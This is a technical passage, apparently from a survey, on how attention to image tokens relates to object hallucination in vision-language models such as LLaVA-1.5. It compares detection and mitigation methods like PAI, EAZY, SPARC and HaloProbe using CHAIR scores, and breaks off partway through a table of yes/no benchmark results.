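But it depends on image tokens that the logit lens can decode. According to the supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths*, F1 was 0.76 on LLaVA-1.5-13B, 0.72 on Shikra and 0.70 on Qwen2-VL-7B. In Qwen2-VL, the lens returned meaningful words only in the last one or two layers. The paper suggests training a decoder for such models instead of relying on the output layer.

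### Covering the attended patches

Decoding a patch does not show whether it caused the error. To test this, *Same Attention, Different Truths* covers the most attended patches with a plain colour and has the model write a new caption. It then divides hallucinations into two kinds, according to whether the hallucinated object still appears in the new caption.

If the object disappears, the paper attributes the hallucination to visual uncertainty. The model misread an ambiguous part of the picture, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that it called a bowl. If the object stays, the paper attributes the hallucination to a contextual prior, meaning that the rest of the scene made the object likely. For example, a description of a kitchen may mention a microwave when there is none. In this second group, the model's attention moved to other patches once the original ones were covered. The original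 patches had often decoded correctly, to "vent" for a hallucinated microwave and "lamp" for a hallucinated chair, but the model did not use those words.

Visual uncertainty was about twice as common as a contextual prior in LLaVA-1.5-7B. This ratio is a rough estimate, because the model rewrites the whole caption after the change, and an object can disappear simply because the new caption mentions different things. In one example from Shikra, covering the patches behind some hallucinated bottles removed the bottles from the caption, but the new caption mentioned several toothbrushes that the first had not. The paper does not report how often objects disappear when random patches are covered, so it may count some contextual errors as visual ones.

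The paper also uses the distinction to correct captions. Covering the patches handles the first kind of error. For an object that survives, the method replaces the model's scores for the next word with the scores that the logit lens gives for the most attended patch. The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports these results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Correction | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
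| None | 49.8% | 20.4% |
| Covering patches only | 34.2% | 13.9% |
| Replacing scores only | 40.8% | 16.4% |
| Both | 26.8% | 10.0% |

On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers that contained a hallucination fell from 32.0% to 14.7%. The share of real objects it mentioned stayed at 51%, so this improvement did not come from saying less. The combined correction also did better than either part alone, which supports the idea that the errors have more than one source.

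Relying on the logit lens can introduce odd errors. In one corrected caption, two benches near a parking lot became "two Hinweis signs". "Hinweis" is German for "notice", and nothing else in the caption suggests why it appears.

### A few image tokens behind a hallucinated object

In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) also removed the patches that hallucinated objects attend to, but usually after the vision encoder and connector had produced the image tokens. They replaced the most attended tokens with zero vectors and generated the caption again.

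One study chose which layer's attention to use by measuring how much of an object's image attention fell inside the box that COCO annotators had drawn around it. In LLaVA-1.5, the share was above 55% from layer 10 to layer 25 and highest in layer 15. The measure does not correct for box size, and a large box would receive much of the attention by chance. Still, layer 15 is in the range where *Same Attention, Different Truths* found fairly low image attention, so a layer can evidently put little attention on the image and still direct it to the right place.

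In the first example, the image shows a fruit stand with bananas and kiwis, and the model hallucinated apples and oranges. Zeroing the 14 image tokens that the words for apples and oranges attended to most removed both fruits from the caption, and the model now mentioned the kiwis. Zeroing just three of those tokens, all from the lower part of a papaya, had the same effect.

The logit lens decoded those three tokens as "apple" and "orange". But in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, the patches the model attended to when it hallucinated an object usually did not decode to that object's name. Both findings can be true if the fruit stand is one of the less common cases. The detector in that paper missed about a fifth of hallucinated objects, and it would miss any whose attended patches decode to the hallucinated object's name. Che and colleagues also acknowledge that the lens does not identify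 all the tokens responsible.

For a larger test, the researchers collected 200 COCO images that reliably made LLaVA-1.5 hallucinate, with 284 hallucinated and 333 real objects. Zeroing the five most attended tokens for each hallucinated object removed 74% of the hallucinated objects, but 32% of the captions still contained a hallucination. Zeroing eight tokens removed about 80% of hallucinated objects, while doing the same for real objects removed about 10% of them.

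Real objects may survive because the image contains more evidence for them. A dog that fills a tenth of the picture covers about 58 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches, so losing eight leaves 50, but a ball that covers only four can disappear completely. The real objects lost in Che and colleagues' experiment were mostly small or near the edge of the picture. The method may therefore measure how much visual evidence there is for an object, which would make small real objects look hallucinated.

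The content that replaces the tokens makes only a small difference. Filling the same five positions with the average of all image tokens removed 67% of hallucinated objects, compared with 63% for a randomly chosen image token and 61% for a neighbouring one. There is no comparison with zeroing five tokens the object did not attend to. If hallucinated objects are fragile, disturbing almost any part of the image might remove some of them.

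The full method, EAZY, does not need to know in advance which objects are hallucinated:

1. It zeroes the most attended image tokens of every object in the first caption and generates a second caption.
2. It treats the objects that disappeared as hallucinated.
3. It restores the other tokens, zeroes only those of the suspected objects, and generates the final caption.

On ordinary COCO images, the last step zeroed an average of nine of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens (1.6%), and CHAIR_S fell from 49.6% to 38.8%. It also fell from 55.8% to 26.6% on Shikra and from 32.8% to 26.8% on LLaVA-NeXT, a later LLaVA model with 2,880 image tokens. Blanking the corresponding patches in the original photograph worked about as well on LLaVA-1.5, lowering CHAIR_S to 39.0%. This suggests that the problem starts with how the patch looks, not with the connector.

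When used to detect hallucinations on the 200 selected images, the zeroing test correctly classified 79% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned, compared with 63% for internal confidence. It performed less well on the other models, with an AUROC of 0.77 on LLaVA-NeXT and 0.69 on Shikra, where each image token combines information from several patches.

Che and colleagues estimate that misleading visual input accounts for 80% of hallucinated objects in images chosen because they cause hallucinations. When they added so much noise that little visible content remained, 20% of the original hallucinated objects still appeared, and they attribute the rest to the image. But as they note, the noise also made the captions shorter. A shorter caption can omit an object for reasons unrelated to what the image shows, so the 80% figure is probably too high.

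Both this estimate and the two-to-one ratio in *Same Attention, Different Truths* come from captions that the model was free to rewrite. A stricter test would keep the original caption fixed up to the object's name, remove the attended patches, and measure how much the name's probability falls.

### Attention sinks in the image

Attention to the image is not always attention to its content, because some image tokens keep drawing attention although they contribute almost nothing to the answer. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang and colleagues (2025) called these tokens visual attention sinks and identified them by unusually large values in particular dimensions of the hidden state.

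*Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens to look for similar tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a patch showing a phone decodes to meaningless words in the early layers and to "phone" after layer 20. Other tokens decode to the same unrelated word, such as "kwiet", in most layers. The paper calls these inert tokens. "Hinweis" in the corrected parking-lot caption may have come from an inert token.

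The method identifies inert tokens in two steps. First, it compiles a list of suspicious words based on how many layers of a token decode to the word, how many tokens the word dominates, and how much attention those tokens receive. Then it classifies an image token as inert if enough of its layers decode to words on the list.

About 1% of image tokens are inert, but three quarters of those are among the 5% that receive the most attention. Removing the inert tokens hardly changed the results on POPE. About 79% of them lie outside the annotated objects, compared with 69% of randomly chosen tokens, a real but modest difference.

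A measure such as SVAR counts attention on inert tokens as attention to the picture. Suppose two words each put 20% of their attention on the image. The first puts 4% on inert tokens and 16% on the rest, while the second puts 10% on inert tokens and 10% on the rest. The first word receives more usable information. Equal totals for real and hallucinated objects could hide such a difference. *Same Attention, Different Truths* lists attention sinks as a source of noise in its method.

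Chen and colleagues compared real and hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. In the 300 heads with the most image attention, a larger share of that attention went to inert tokens when the models named a hallucinated object than when they named a real one. In a separate selection of 450 heads, non-inert image tokens received more attention when the object was real.

The result for the share of image attention that goes to inert tokens is the stronger evidence. A longer caption dilutes attention on all image tokens, so less attention on the useful ones could simply mean that the word came late. Dilution does not affect the share, because for a fixed query it reduces both parts of the ratio by the same factor. Later words may still favour inert tokens for another reason, and Chen and colleagues did not match words by position. They show how the values are distributed but do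 not report how well either measure would detect hallucinations.

Inert tokens might also explain why SVAR is weak on Shikra, despite that model's very high image attention. Shikra directed a larger share of its image attention to inert tokens than any other model tested. If most of that attention goes to tokens without useful content, the total is a poor guide to what the model has picked up from the image.

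About 43% of the inert tokens that Chen and colleagues identified were not found by Kang and colleagues' method. Chen and colleagues argue that their method is more precise, because it was better at finding tokens that stayed among the ten most attended throughout the first five steps of a caption. But this comparison favours their method, because they had used attention during the first ten steps to compile their list of suspicious words.

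They also tried combining their method of strengthening image attention with a penalty on attention to inert tokens. CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 was 18.2% without this penalty and between 19.0% and 20.2% with it. The differences are about the size of chance variation, so the penalty did not help. High attention to inert tokens thus seems to indicate that a word lacks visual support, but not to cause the hallucination.

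### Scattered and sharp attention

The spread of attention across the image may also help detect hallucinations, and the detector in *Beyond the Global Scores* relies on this idea. When a model mentions a dog that is in the image, it should attend mainly to the dog, but if there is no dog, it has no obvious place to attend to.

Entropy, a common measure of how spread out attention is, doesn't depend on where the patches are. If two patches each get half the attention, the entropy is 0.69 whether they are side by side on the dog or at opposite corners of the picture. A detector of scattered attention therefore also needs data on each patch's position or the object it belongs to.

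Hu and colleagues found that attention entropy was higher before hallucinated objects than before real ones, and that the difference grew as the model got closer to naming the object. They calculated entropy over all the tokens the model could attend to, including the prompt and the caption, so higher entropy does not necessarily mean that attention was more spread out over the image. Their sampling rule also makes hallucinated objects appear later in the caption, when attention has more text to spread over.

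Their detector combines entropy with the image attention of every head and three measures of attention to text. It reached an AUROC of 91.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 90.5% on InternVL3.5-8B. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it caught 86% of hallucinated cases and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. These figures imply that about half of the test cases were hallucinated, but in their ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B captions, only 13% to 14% of the objects mentioned were. At that rate, about half of the detector's warnings would be correct.

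Hu and colleagues tested whether the detector's timing was useful, but did not compare the detector with word position. Contrastive decoding runs the model a second time on a distorted input and subtracts some of the resulting scores, to suppress words that the model would choose without proper visual evidence. Their method uses contrastive decoding only when the detector flags a risk, which happened at about 70% of steps.

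On 100 COCO images, averaged over five versions of contrastive decoding, CHAIR_S was 36.4% with the correction at every step, 36.9% with it at a random 70% of steps, and 32.4% with it at steps selected by the detector. The share of real objects mentioned also rose, from 40.7% with correction at every step to 44.8% with the detector. The sample is small, but the attention features seem to contain information about when to intervene, though these results don't show whether it comes from spread, position or something else.

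Measuring how widely attention is spread is unlikely to catch every kind of hallucination, because attention can be as sharp when a model misnames a visible object as when it names one correctly. In EAZY's examples, attention for hallucinated apples was scattered over a papaya and kiwis, but attention for a hallucinated baseball glove was all on a baseball. Attention for a hallucinated television was mostly on a microwave, and for a hallucinated laptop it was mostly on a black notebook.

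Similarly, the study of verbs found that the model attended only slightly less to the area around the person and the object when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model can attend to the right area and still fail to understand the action.

Mann and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence against using the sharpness of attention by itself. Across 3,090 test items, sharpness had almost no correlation with whether the model answered correctly. Yet masking the most attended patches reduced accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, so the model evidently relied on them.

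These two results are compatible even if the tasks don't differ. Suppose a model attends sharply to a notebook in two trials, and calls it a notebook in one and a laptop in the other. The sharpness of its attention would not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, but covering the notebook would probably change both. Attention would then help identify the evidence the model used, but the error would come from how the model interpreted that evidence. EAZY's results are consistent with this, since removing attended image tokens usually removed the false object that depended on them.

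The difference in tasks may still explain why spread looks more useful in captions. A question usually directs the model to something in the picture, so its attention can have a clear target whether the answer is right or wrong. In a caption, the model can add an object because it suits the scene, and then there may be no particular region to attend to. Spread could detect some of those additions but miss cases where the model misidentifies a real object. It could also wrongly flag real objects that fill much of the picture, such as a beach or a crowd, because attention to them is naturally wide.

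## Does raising attention to the image reduce hallucinated objects?

On LLaVA-1.5, adding to the attention scores of image tokens can halve the share of captions that contain a hallucinated object, but the captions then tend to name fewer real objects and sometimes repeat themselves. Methods that choose between captions or edit them, without changing the model's attention, do at least as well and also work on newer models.

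### Boosting every image token

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, introduced PAI, which most later methods use as a comparison. They noticed that models often name the same hallucinated object when the image is gone and only the preceding text remains. They call this text inertia, and PAI counters it in two steps. The first raises the score of every image token *j* before the softmax:

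$$s_j \leftarrow s_j + \alpha\,|s_j|$$

With *α* = 0.5, a score of 4 becomes 6, which multiplies its exponential by 7.4. Liu and colleagues argue that this strengthens the model's attention in its original direction, but it does so only for positive scores. A score of −4 becomes −2, which also multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so a patch that matches the query badly gets the same relative boost as one that matches it well. A score of 0 does not change.

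The second step runs the model again without the image and subtracts part of that prediction:

$$p(y) = \gamma\,p(y\mid \text{image, text}) - (\gamma-1)\,p(y\mid \text{text})$$

Suppose "fork" has a probability of 0.30 with the image and 0.60 without it, while "plate" has 0.28 with the image and 0.05 without it. With *γ* = 1.1, the value Liu and colleagues use, "fork" gets a score of 0.27 and "plate" gets 0.303, so the model picks "plate" instead of "fork".

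On 500 COCO images, PAI lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 46.6% to 24.8% with greedy decoding, Shikra's from 51.2% to 37.6% and MiniGPT-4's from 32.8% to 26.3%. The strength of the boost matters a great deal. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 in a separate test, with *γ* fixed at 1.1:

| *α* | CHAIR_S (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No PAI | 46.2 | 75.9 |
| 0.2 | 47.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 74.7 |
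| 0.6 | 7.8 | 62.6 |

At a boost of 0.7, the output broke down and Liu and colleagues stopped the experiment. A weak boost of 0.2 did not help even with the second step active, so the first step seems to account for most of the benefit on this model. Raising *γ* from 1.1 to 2.0 also made almost no difference to LLaVA-1.5. On MiniGPT-4, it lowered CHAIR_S from 21.2% to 8.4%, but F1 fell from 70.3 to 64.3.

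### Boosting the patches that many heads score strongly

Jiang and colleagues, who developed SVAR, also designed a boost. In their examples, the heads in layers 5 to 18 look at the same object when the model names something real, and at different objects when it hallucinates. Their method therefore uses all *H* heads of a layer to decide how much to add to each image token's score:

$$s_j^{(h)} \leftarrow s_j^{(h)} + \frac{\alpha}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H}\bigl|s_j^{(h')}\bigr|$$

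In a layer with four heads and *α* = 0.5, if one head gives a patch a score of 4 and the others give it 0, every head adds 0.5 to its score for that patch. If all four give it 4, every head adds 2. The absolute value causes the same problem as in PAI, since every head also adds 2 when all four score the patch at −4.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the boost lowered CHAIR_S from 53.0% to 25.0%, but the result depended on the layers:

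| Boosted layers | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 15.6 | 76.7 |
| 0–4 | 31.0 | 10.4 | 77.1 |
| 5–18 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 76.1 |
| 19–26 | 53.4 | 14.3 | 77.5 |
| 27–31 | 53.4 | 15.7 | 77.2 |

Boosting the last five layers raised hallucination by 0.4 points, or two captions out of 500. Jiang and colleagues say this made hallucination worse, but it is safer to treat it as no effect. Their result for layers 0 to 4 deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Boosting these five layers achieved about four fifths of the reduction that boosting fourteen middle layers did, and F1 rose slightly. Since boosting the last five layers had no effect, the number of layers can't be what matters most.

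The boost also reduced hallucination more in long captions. With a 64-token limit, it lowered CHAIR_S from 23.8% to 18.2%, while ordinary beam search did slightly better, at 17.6%. Most of the benefit at the 512-token limit therefore comes from the later part of the caption.

### Why PAI's score varies between papers

Jiang and colleagues report a CHAIR_S of 24.2% for PAI on LLaVA-1.5-7B, while Zohrabi and colleagues, who reran the official code, report 34.5%. Ordinary decoding scored nearly the same in both comparisons, so the baseline does not explain the gap. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because two random samples of 500 images would rarely differ by ten points.

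The prompts do differ. Two other papers that propose new boosts ran PAI on the same model: *Visual Attention Never Fades* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) and *See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

| Comparison | Prompt | Ordinary decoding (%) | PAI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | "Please help me describe the image in detail" | 46.6 | 24.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | "Please help me describe the image in detail" | 53.0 | 24.2 |
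| Zohrabi and colleagues | "Please describe this image in detail" | 51.6 | 34.5 |
| Jung and colleagues | "Please describe this image in detail" | 54.0 | 34.9 |
| Lei and colleagues | "Please describe the image in detail" (in their examples) | 56.6 | 54.0 |

PAI scores about 24% with its original prompt and about 35% with the second one. The wording could plausibly explain this gap, but none of these papers changed only the prompt, and small differences in code could matter too. CHAIR_S fell by 18 points when PAI's *α* rose from 0.4 to 0.5, so anything that weakens the boost as much as lowering *α* by 0.06 would account for the gap.

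Lei and colleagues found almost no benefit, and the prompt probably doesn't explain why. Their limit of 128 tokens probably doesn't either, since PAI still scored 24.2% at that limit in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. Random sampling could be part of the explanation, if Lei and colleagues used it instead of greedy decoding. In the original tests with sampling, PAI lowered CHAIR_S only from 58.2% to 43.4%.

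### Fewer errors, fewer objects

A model can get a better CHAIR score by leaving out the objects it is most likely to get wrong. For example, a model might name eight objects per caption, with a 5% chance of error for each of the first four and a 20% chance for each of the last four. CHAIR_I would then average 12.5%, and if the errors are independent, CHAIR_S, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, would be 67%. If the model stopped after four objects, CHAIR_I would drop to 5% and CHAIR_S to 19%. It would be no better at recognizing objects, and it would name an average of 3.8 real objects per caption instead of 7.

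Jung and colleagues measured what PAI loses in this way, averaging five runs of 500 COCO images each. Precision, the share of named objects that are real, rose from 84.7% to 90.6%, while recall fell from 79.5% to 72.4%. If the images contained 1,000 objects and no caption mentioned the same object twice, the ordinary model would name about 795 real objects and 144 hallucinated ones, and the model with PAI about 724 and 75. PAI would remove roughly one real object for every hallucinated one.

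F1 doesn't show this trade-off, because higher precision offsets lower recall. Jiang and colleagues report an F1 of 76.7 before the boost and 76.1 after it, and take the small change as a sign that the captions stay detailed. If precision is 1 minus CHAIR_I, as Jung and colleagues define it, these scores imply that recall fell from about 70% to 64%. By the same calculation, the boost in layers 0 to 4 lowered recall by less than three points.

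To look for the reason, Jung and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 3,000 detailed photographs and compared its attention maps over the image at each of the first 100 tokens. Normally, the map changes as the caption moves from one thing to the next. With a PAI-style boost, it stayed much the same, and the model put relatively more attention on image tokens that act as sinks. Attention already tends to settle on these tokens late in an ordinary caption, and a boost that depends on current scores increases it further. *PAINT* (2025) likewise criticises PAI for amplifying noise by raising attention to all image tokens by the same factor.

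### Repetition

A model that keeps attending to the same patches may also keep describing them. Zheng and colleagues found that PAI made captions repetitive. In one description of a harbour, the model mentioned the docked boats in sentence after sentence.

Zohrabi and colleagues measured repetition in 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, using greedy decoding with and without an attention intervention that they do not name:

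| Average per caption | Ordinary | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Different tokens | 53.8 | 49.5 |
| Share of token pairs that repeat an earlier pair | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Longest repeated stretch, in tokens | 3.2 | 7.0 |

In the worst examples, the model gets stuck in an endless loop, as when a description of a pan of rice and broccoli turns into "rice and rice pilaf with rice" over and over. The averages don't show how often this happens, but the increase in length allows a rough estimate. A caption that loops until the 512-token limit is about 420 tokens longer than usual, so if loops were the only reason for the extra length, about 1% of captions would have one. Loops in 1% of captions could lower the average vocabulary by at most half a token, which is too little to explain the drop, so mild repetition must be fairly common.

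Boosting attention to the image does not always shorten captions, so a check on length alone would miss repetition. Repetition can even improve the score. If a program counts every mention, a caption that names four real objects and one hallucinated one has a CHAIR_I of 20%, and adding five more mentions of real objects in total lowers it to 10%.

### More selective boosts

SPARC, the method of Jung and colleagues, boosts only patches that suddenly become relevant. For each image token it compares the current attention $a_j$ with a running average $\tilde a_j$ from earlier steps:

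$$r_j = \frac{a_j-\tilde a_j}{\tilde a_j}$$

On LLaVA-1.5, SPARC selects an image token when $r_j$ exceeds 1.5, meaning its attention is more than 2.5 times its recent average. Each selection multiplies the token's influence by 1.1 for the rest of the caption, so a token selected ten times counts 2.6 times as much. These boosts accumulate as the text grows, which offsets some of the decay. SPARC multiplies the stored value vectors and leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the image contributes more without directly reducing attention to the text.

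IKOD shortens the text sequence by averaging text tokens, which raises attention to the image for a fixed query. It makes a second prediction from the shortened sequence and combines it with the ordinary one. IKOD keeps the full text in memory and uses the shortened sequence only for that step. An adaptive version, IKOD-A, tracks how far image attention has decayed and can skip the second prediction.

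Yang and colleagues report recall for IKOD, which allows a comparison with the results of Jung and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5:

| Method | CHAIR_S (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAI | 54.0 → 34.9 | 79.5 → 72.4 |
| IKOD | 50.8 → 40.2 | 77.3 → 75.6 |
| IKOD-A | 50.8 → 47.2 | 77.3 → 79.0 |
| SPARC | 54.0 → 51.5 | 79.5 → 80.0 |

The larger the reduction in CHAIR_S, the worse the result for recall. SPARC and IKOD-A had similar results, with the smallest reductions in CHAIR_S. IKOD looks like the best compromise. It reduced the number of captions with errors by a fifth while lowering recall by less than two points, and its captions were two words longer than the ordinary ones. Jung and colleagues say SPARC has a small effect on CHAIR_S because it starts gradually, so it has little influence on early hallucinations, and one of those is enough to make the whole caption count as wrong. SPARC's captions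 did match detailed human-written descriptions better. On one dataset, GPT-4o's score for this match rose from 56.4 to 61.5 with SPARC, compared with 56.9 for PAI.

Lei and colleagues call their method CAI. It gives each image token its own boost, and applies it only in deep layers and only when the model seems uncertain:

$$s_j \leftarrow s_j + w_j\,|s_j|, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c_j}}$$

Here $c_j$ is the cosine similarity between the image token and the current text token in the lowest layer. To measure uncertainty, CAI applies the logit lens to the text token in each layer and calculates the entropy of the resulting probabilities.

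The method is less selective than it sounds. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so $w_j$ ranges only from 0.27 to 0.73. A patch unrelated to the word gets 0.5, the same value PAI gives every patch on LLaVA-1.5. In the published algorithm, the lowest layer holds the last word written, not the next word, so just before the model writes "motorcycle", the patches may be compared with "a". The uncertainty threshold is also low. The best value on a set of yes/no questions was 0.1. With natural logarithms, a model that assigns 98% probability to one word and 2% to another has an entropy of 0.098, just under that threshold.

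Even so, CAI lowered CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 from 56.6% to 39.6%, and to 43.6% without the subtraction step it borrows from PAI. On InstructBLIP, the score fell only from 54.2% to 52.8%. The main results don't include recall. They are also hard to reconcile with the earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, in which boosting layers 27 to 31 did not improve captions, because CAI worked best on the yes/no questions when it started at layer 27. Lei and colleagues note that CAI can miss confident errors. When the model confidently named a plane that was not there, entropy stayed below the threshold, so CAI did not apply the boost.

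Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, select which attention heads to adjust rather than when to adjust attention. They switched off LLaVA-1.5's heads one at a time and measured how much the probability of hallucinated words fell. In the 20 heads with the largest effect, text received 5.1 times as much attention as the image, compared with 1.5 times in the 20 heads with the smallest effect. When attention to text in the first group exceeds a threshold, their method, AIR, multiplies attention to text by 0.1 and attention to the image by 3.5. This would change a ratio of about 5 to 1 in favour of text to 7 to 1 in favour of the image. A further step evens out the attention weights.

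AIR lowered CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 from 51.8% to 28.8%, and changing only the balance between text and image lowered it to 32.1%. F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.86, which implies that recall did not fall. The model's score on MM-Vet, a broad test of vision and language skills, rose from 27.6 to 32.0, whereas AD-HH, an earlier method that alters selected heads, lowered it to 23.5. If these results hold elsewhere, changing a few well-chosen heads avoids much of the damage a general boost causes. But Sun and colleagues do not report how often the model repeats itself, and multiplying attention by such large factors could well cause repetition.

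More attention to the image may also be the wrong remedy for some errors. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) describes two patterns behind hallucinations, too much focus on the text and too much focus on the image, and proposes balancing the two modalities.

Changing attention adds little decoding time. Lei and colleagues measured 90 milliseconds per token for ordinary decoding, 91 with PAI's boost and 92 with CAI's. The full PAI and CAI methods take 124 and 131 milliseconds because they also run the model a second time without the image.

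### Leaving attention alone

Zohrabi and colleagues use their detector, HaloProbe, to reduce hallucinations without interfering with the model. In one version, the model writes five alternative continuations of up to 20 tokens, HaloProbe scores the objects in each, and the model carries on from the best one. The score to minimise is

$$S = n_{\text{hal}} + p_{\text{hal}} - 0.1\,(n_{\text{real}} + p_{\text{real}})$$

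where the *n* terms count the objects that HaloProbe considers hallucinated or real, and the *p* terms, which mainly break ties, reflect its confidence. Leaving out the *p* terms, a continuation with four real objects and one hallucinated one scores 0.6. One with only two real objects scores −0.2 and wins. A single suspected hallucination outweighs nine real objects, but between two clean continuations the more detailed one wins, so the model has some incentive not to fall silent.

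The other version edits the caption after it is complete. HaloProbe marks suspected hallucinations, and a second model, GPT-5, deletes them and repairs the grammar. GPT-5 has instructions not to add anything or remove unmarked objects.

On LLaVA-1.5, choosing between continuations lowered CHAIR_S from 52.0% to 25.2% and raised F1 from 74.6 to 76.1. Deleting marked objects from greedy captions lowered CHAIR_S from 51.6% to 17.6%, with F1 practically unchanged. That is better than the 25.0% from the boost by Jiang and colleagues, and it leaves the model's own sentences largely intact. Deletion also lowers recall, by about five points according to the same calculation as before, because the detector flags some real objects.

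HaloProbe has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on CHAIR labels for captions of 2,500 COCO images and then evaluated with CHAIR. A trained detector can learn to predict CHAIR's labelling mistakes, whereas PAI and the other attention-boosting methods don't use labels. A fairer test would use photographs from another collection, or human judges.

The deletion method also seems to depend more on where an object comes in the caption and how often it is mentioned than on attention. CHAIR_S after deletion was 17.6% for the full method, 20.0% without the attention of individual heads, and 37.4% without position and repetition. Zohrabi and colleagues do not give F1 for these variants, so some may simply have deleted more than others.

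Both versions also work on newer models, which hallucinate less to begin with:

| Model | Method | CHAIR_S (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Deletion, greedy captions | 24.8 → 12.2 | 74.6 → 74.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | Choice of continuations | 25.8 → 15.6 | 74.9 → 75.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | Deletion, greedy captions | 31.6 → 16.6 | 74.5 → 75.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | Choice of continuations | 34.6 → 15.0 | 73.7 → 74.0 |

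Deletion halved CHAIR_S on both models, a drop of 13 to 15 points. The drop was smaller than the 34 points on LLaVA-1.5 because these two models made fewer errors to begin with.

There is much less evidence of this kind for boosting attention. The main tests of PAI, CAI, AIR and the boost by Jiang and colleagues all use models from 2023. Jung and colleagues tested SPARC on Qwen2-VL, where the score for matching human descriptions rose by only 1.4 points, from 78.3 to 79.7, compared with 5.1 points on LLaVA-1.5. TARAC's improvement on Qwen2-VL came with much shorter captions. A boost that works on LLaVA-1.5 may have little to fix in a better model, and its harm to recall and fluency could then outweigh the benefit.

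## Is low image attention a cause of hallucination or a correlate?

Directly changing a model's attention changes how often it hallucinates, so attention plays a causal part. But these experiments do not show that errors usually come from too little attention to the image. In a small set of LLaVA-1.5's heads, weakening attention to text prevents many hallucinated objects, while strengthening attention to the image does not. On yes/no questions, moving attention to the question usually improves accuracy more than moving it to the image.

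### Four explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation is that low attention to the image causes hallucination. The model uses too little information from the image and guesses the rest.

The model's reliance on language patterns could instead cause both low image attention and hallucination. If the text so far makes "fork" likely, some heads may attend strongly to that text and make the model more likely to output "fork". Those heads then have less attention left for the image, but this drop would accompany the hallucination without causing it.

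Low image attention and hallucination could also both result from an object being mentioned late in the caption, because a long caption dilutes attention to the image and the objects left to mention are mostly hard to recognise. Finally, a blurred patch could cause a hallucination even when image attention is high. For example, the model might attend to a dark notebook and call it a laptop.

These explanations differ in what should happen if researchers change the attention or the picture while the word stays at the same place in the caption:

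| Explanation | More attention to the image | Less attention to text | Attended patches covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low attention causes the error | Fewer errors | Fewer errors, if the image gains influence | No fewer errors |
| A language habit causes both | Little change while the text keeps its influence | Fewer errors | Little change |
| Late position causes both | Little change | Little change | Little change |
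| A blurred patch misleads the model | No improvement, perhaps more errors | Little change | Fewer errors |

The table separates four cases that can all occur in the same set of captions. If half of the errors came from blurred patches and half from language habits, covering patches would remove the first half, and weakening attention to text would remove the second. Each experiment would then seem to confirm a different explanation. Earlier results suggest such a mixture. Covering the attended patches removed many but not all of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated objects, and asking for small objects first moved the errors towards the start of the caption.

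### Why a successful boost proves little

Methods such as PAI raise the attention scores of image tokens, and LLaVA-1.5 then hallucinates less. Because attention weights sum to 1, this boost also takes weight from the text. For example, if a head puts 20% of its attention on the image and 80% on text, multiplying every image token's exponentiated score by 7.4 raises the image's share to 65% and lowers the text's to 35%. Fewer errors after such a change would fit two explanations equally well: the model attended too little to the image, or it attended too much to the text.

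Boosting attention to the image also changes what the model writes, and once one word differs, the model predicts every later word from a different text. In one test, PAI removed about one real object for every hallucinated one, so part of its benefit came from naming fewer objects. A cleaner test would keep the caption fixed up to the object's name, change attention only at that step, and compare the effect on the names of hallucinated and real objects.

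Even that test would show only that extra image attention helps, not that a lack of it caused the error. More information from the picture might correct an error that began with a language habit. To show that low attention caused the error, researchers would need evidence that image attention was unusually low beforehand, and that lowering it as the model names a real object makes the model name an absent one instead. Average image attention in LLaVA-1.5 does not meet the first condition, since it hardly differs between first mentions of real and hallucinated objects at the same position.

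An experiment that boosts attention to image tokens without reducing hallucination is also inconclusive, because the boost may have been too weak or may have changed attention heads that have little influence on the object word.

### Moving attention on yes/no questions

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, controlled where the extra attention came from. They divided LLaVA-1.5-7B's input into the image, the user's question and a "system" part, which covers everything before the image, including the start-of-sequence token. Earlier studies found that the system part often receives more than 70% of all attention, much of it on attention sinks.

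In layers 25 to 32, the last quarter of the model, the experiment moved all the attention from one part of the input to another. If the system prompt had 70%, the image 20% and the question 10%, moving the system prompt's attention to the question would raise the question to 80% and leave the image at 20%. An improvement would then not require more direct attention to the image.

They used six benchmarks with pairs of similar prompts, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no":

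- BEAF asks about objects in photographs before and after someone digitally removed one.
- HallusionBench covers charts, optical illusions and reasoning.
- NaturalBench checks the same captions against similar images.
- SugarCrepe checks slightly different captions against the same image.
- Winoground uses captions that differ only in word order.
- MME has many questions about artworks, landmarks, films and scenes.

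The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each transfer:

| Benchmark | No change | Question to image | System prompt to image | System prompt to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 82.4 | 85.8 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| HallusionBench | 45.6 | 47.2 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
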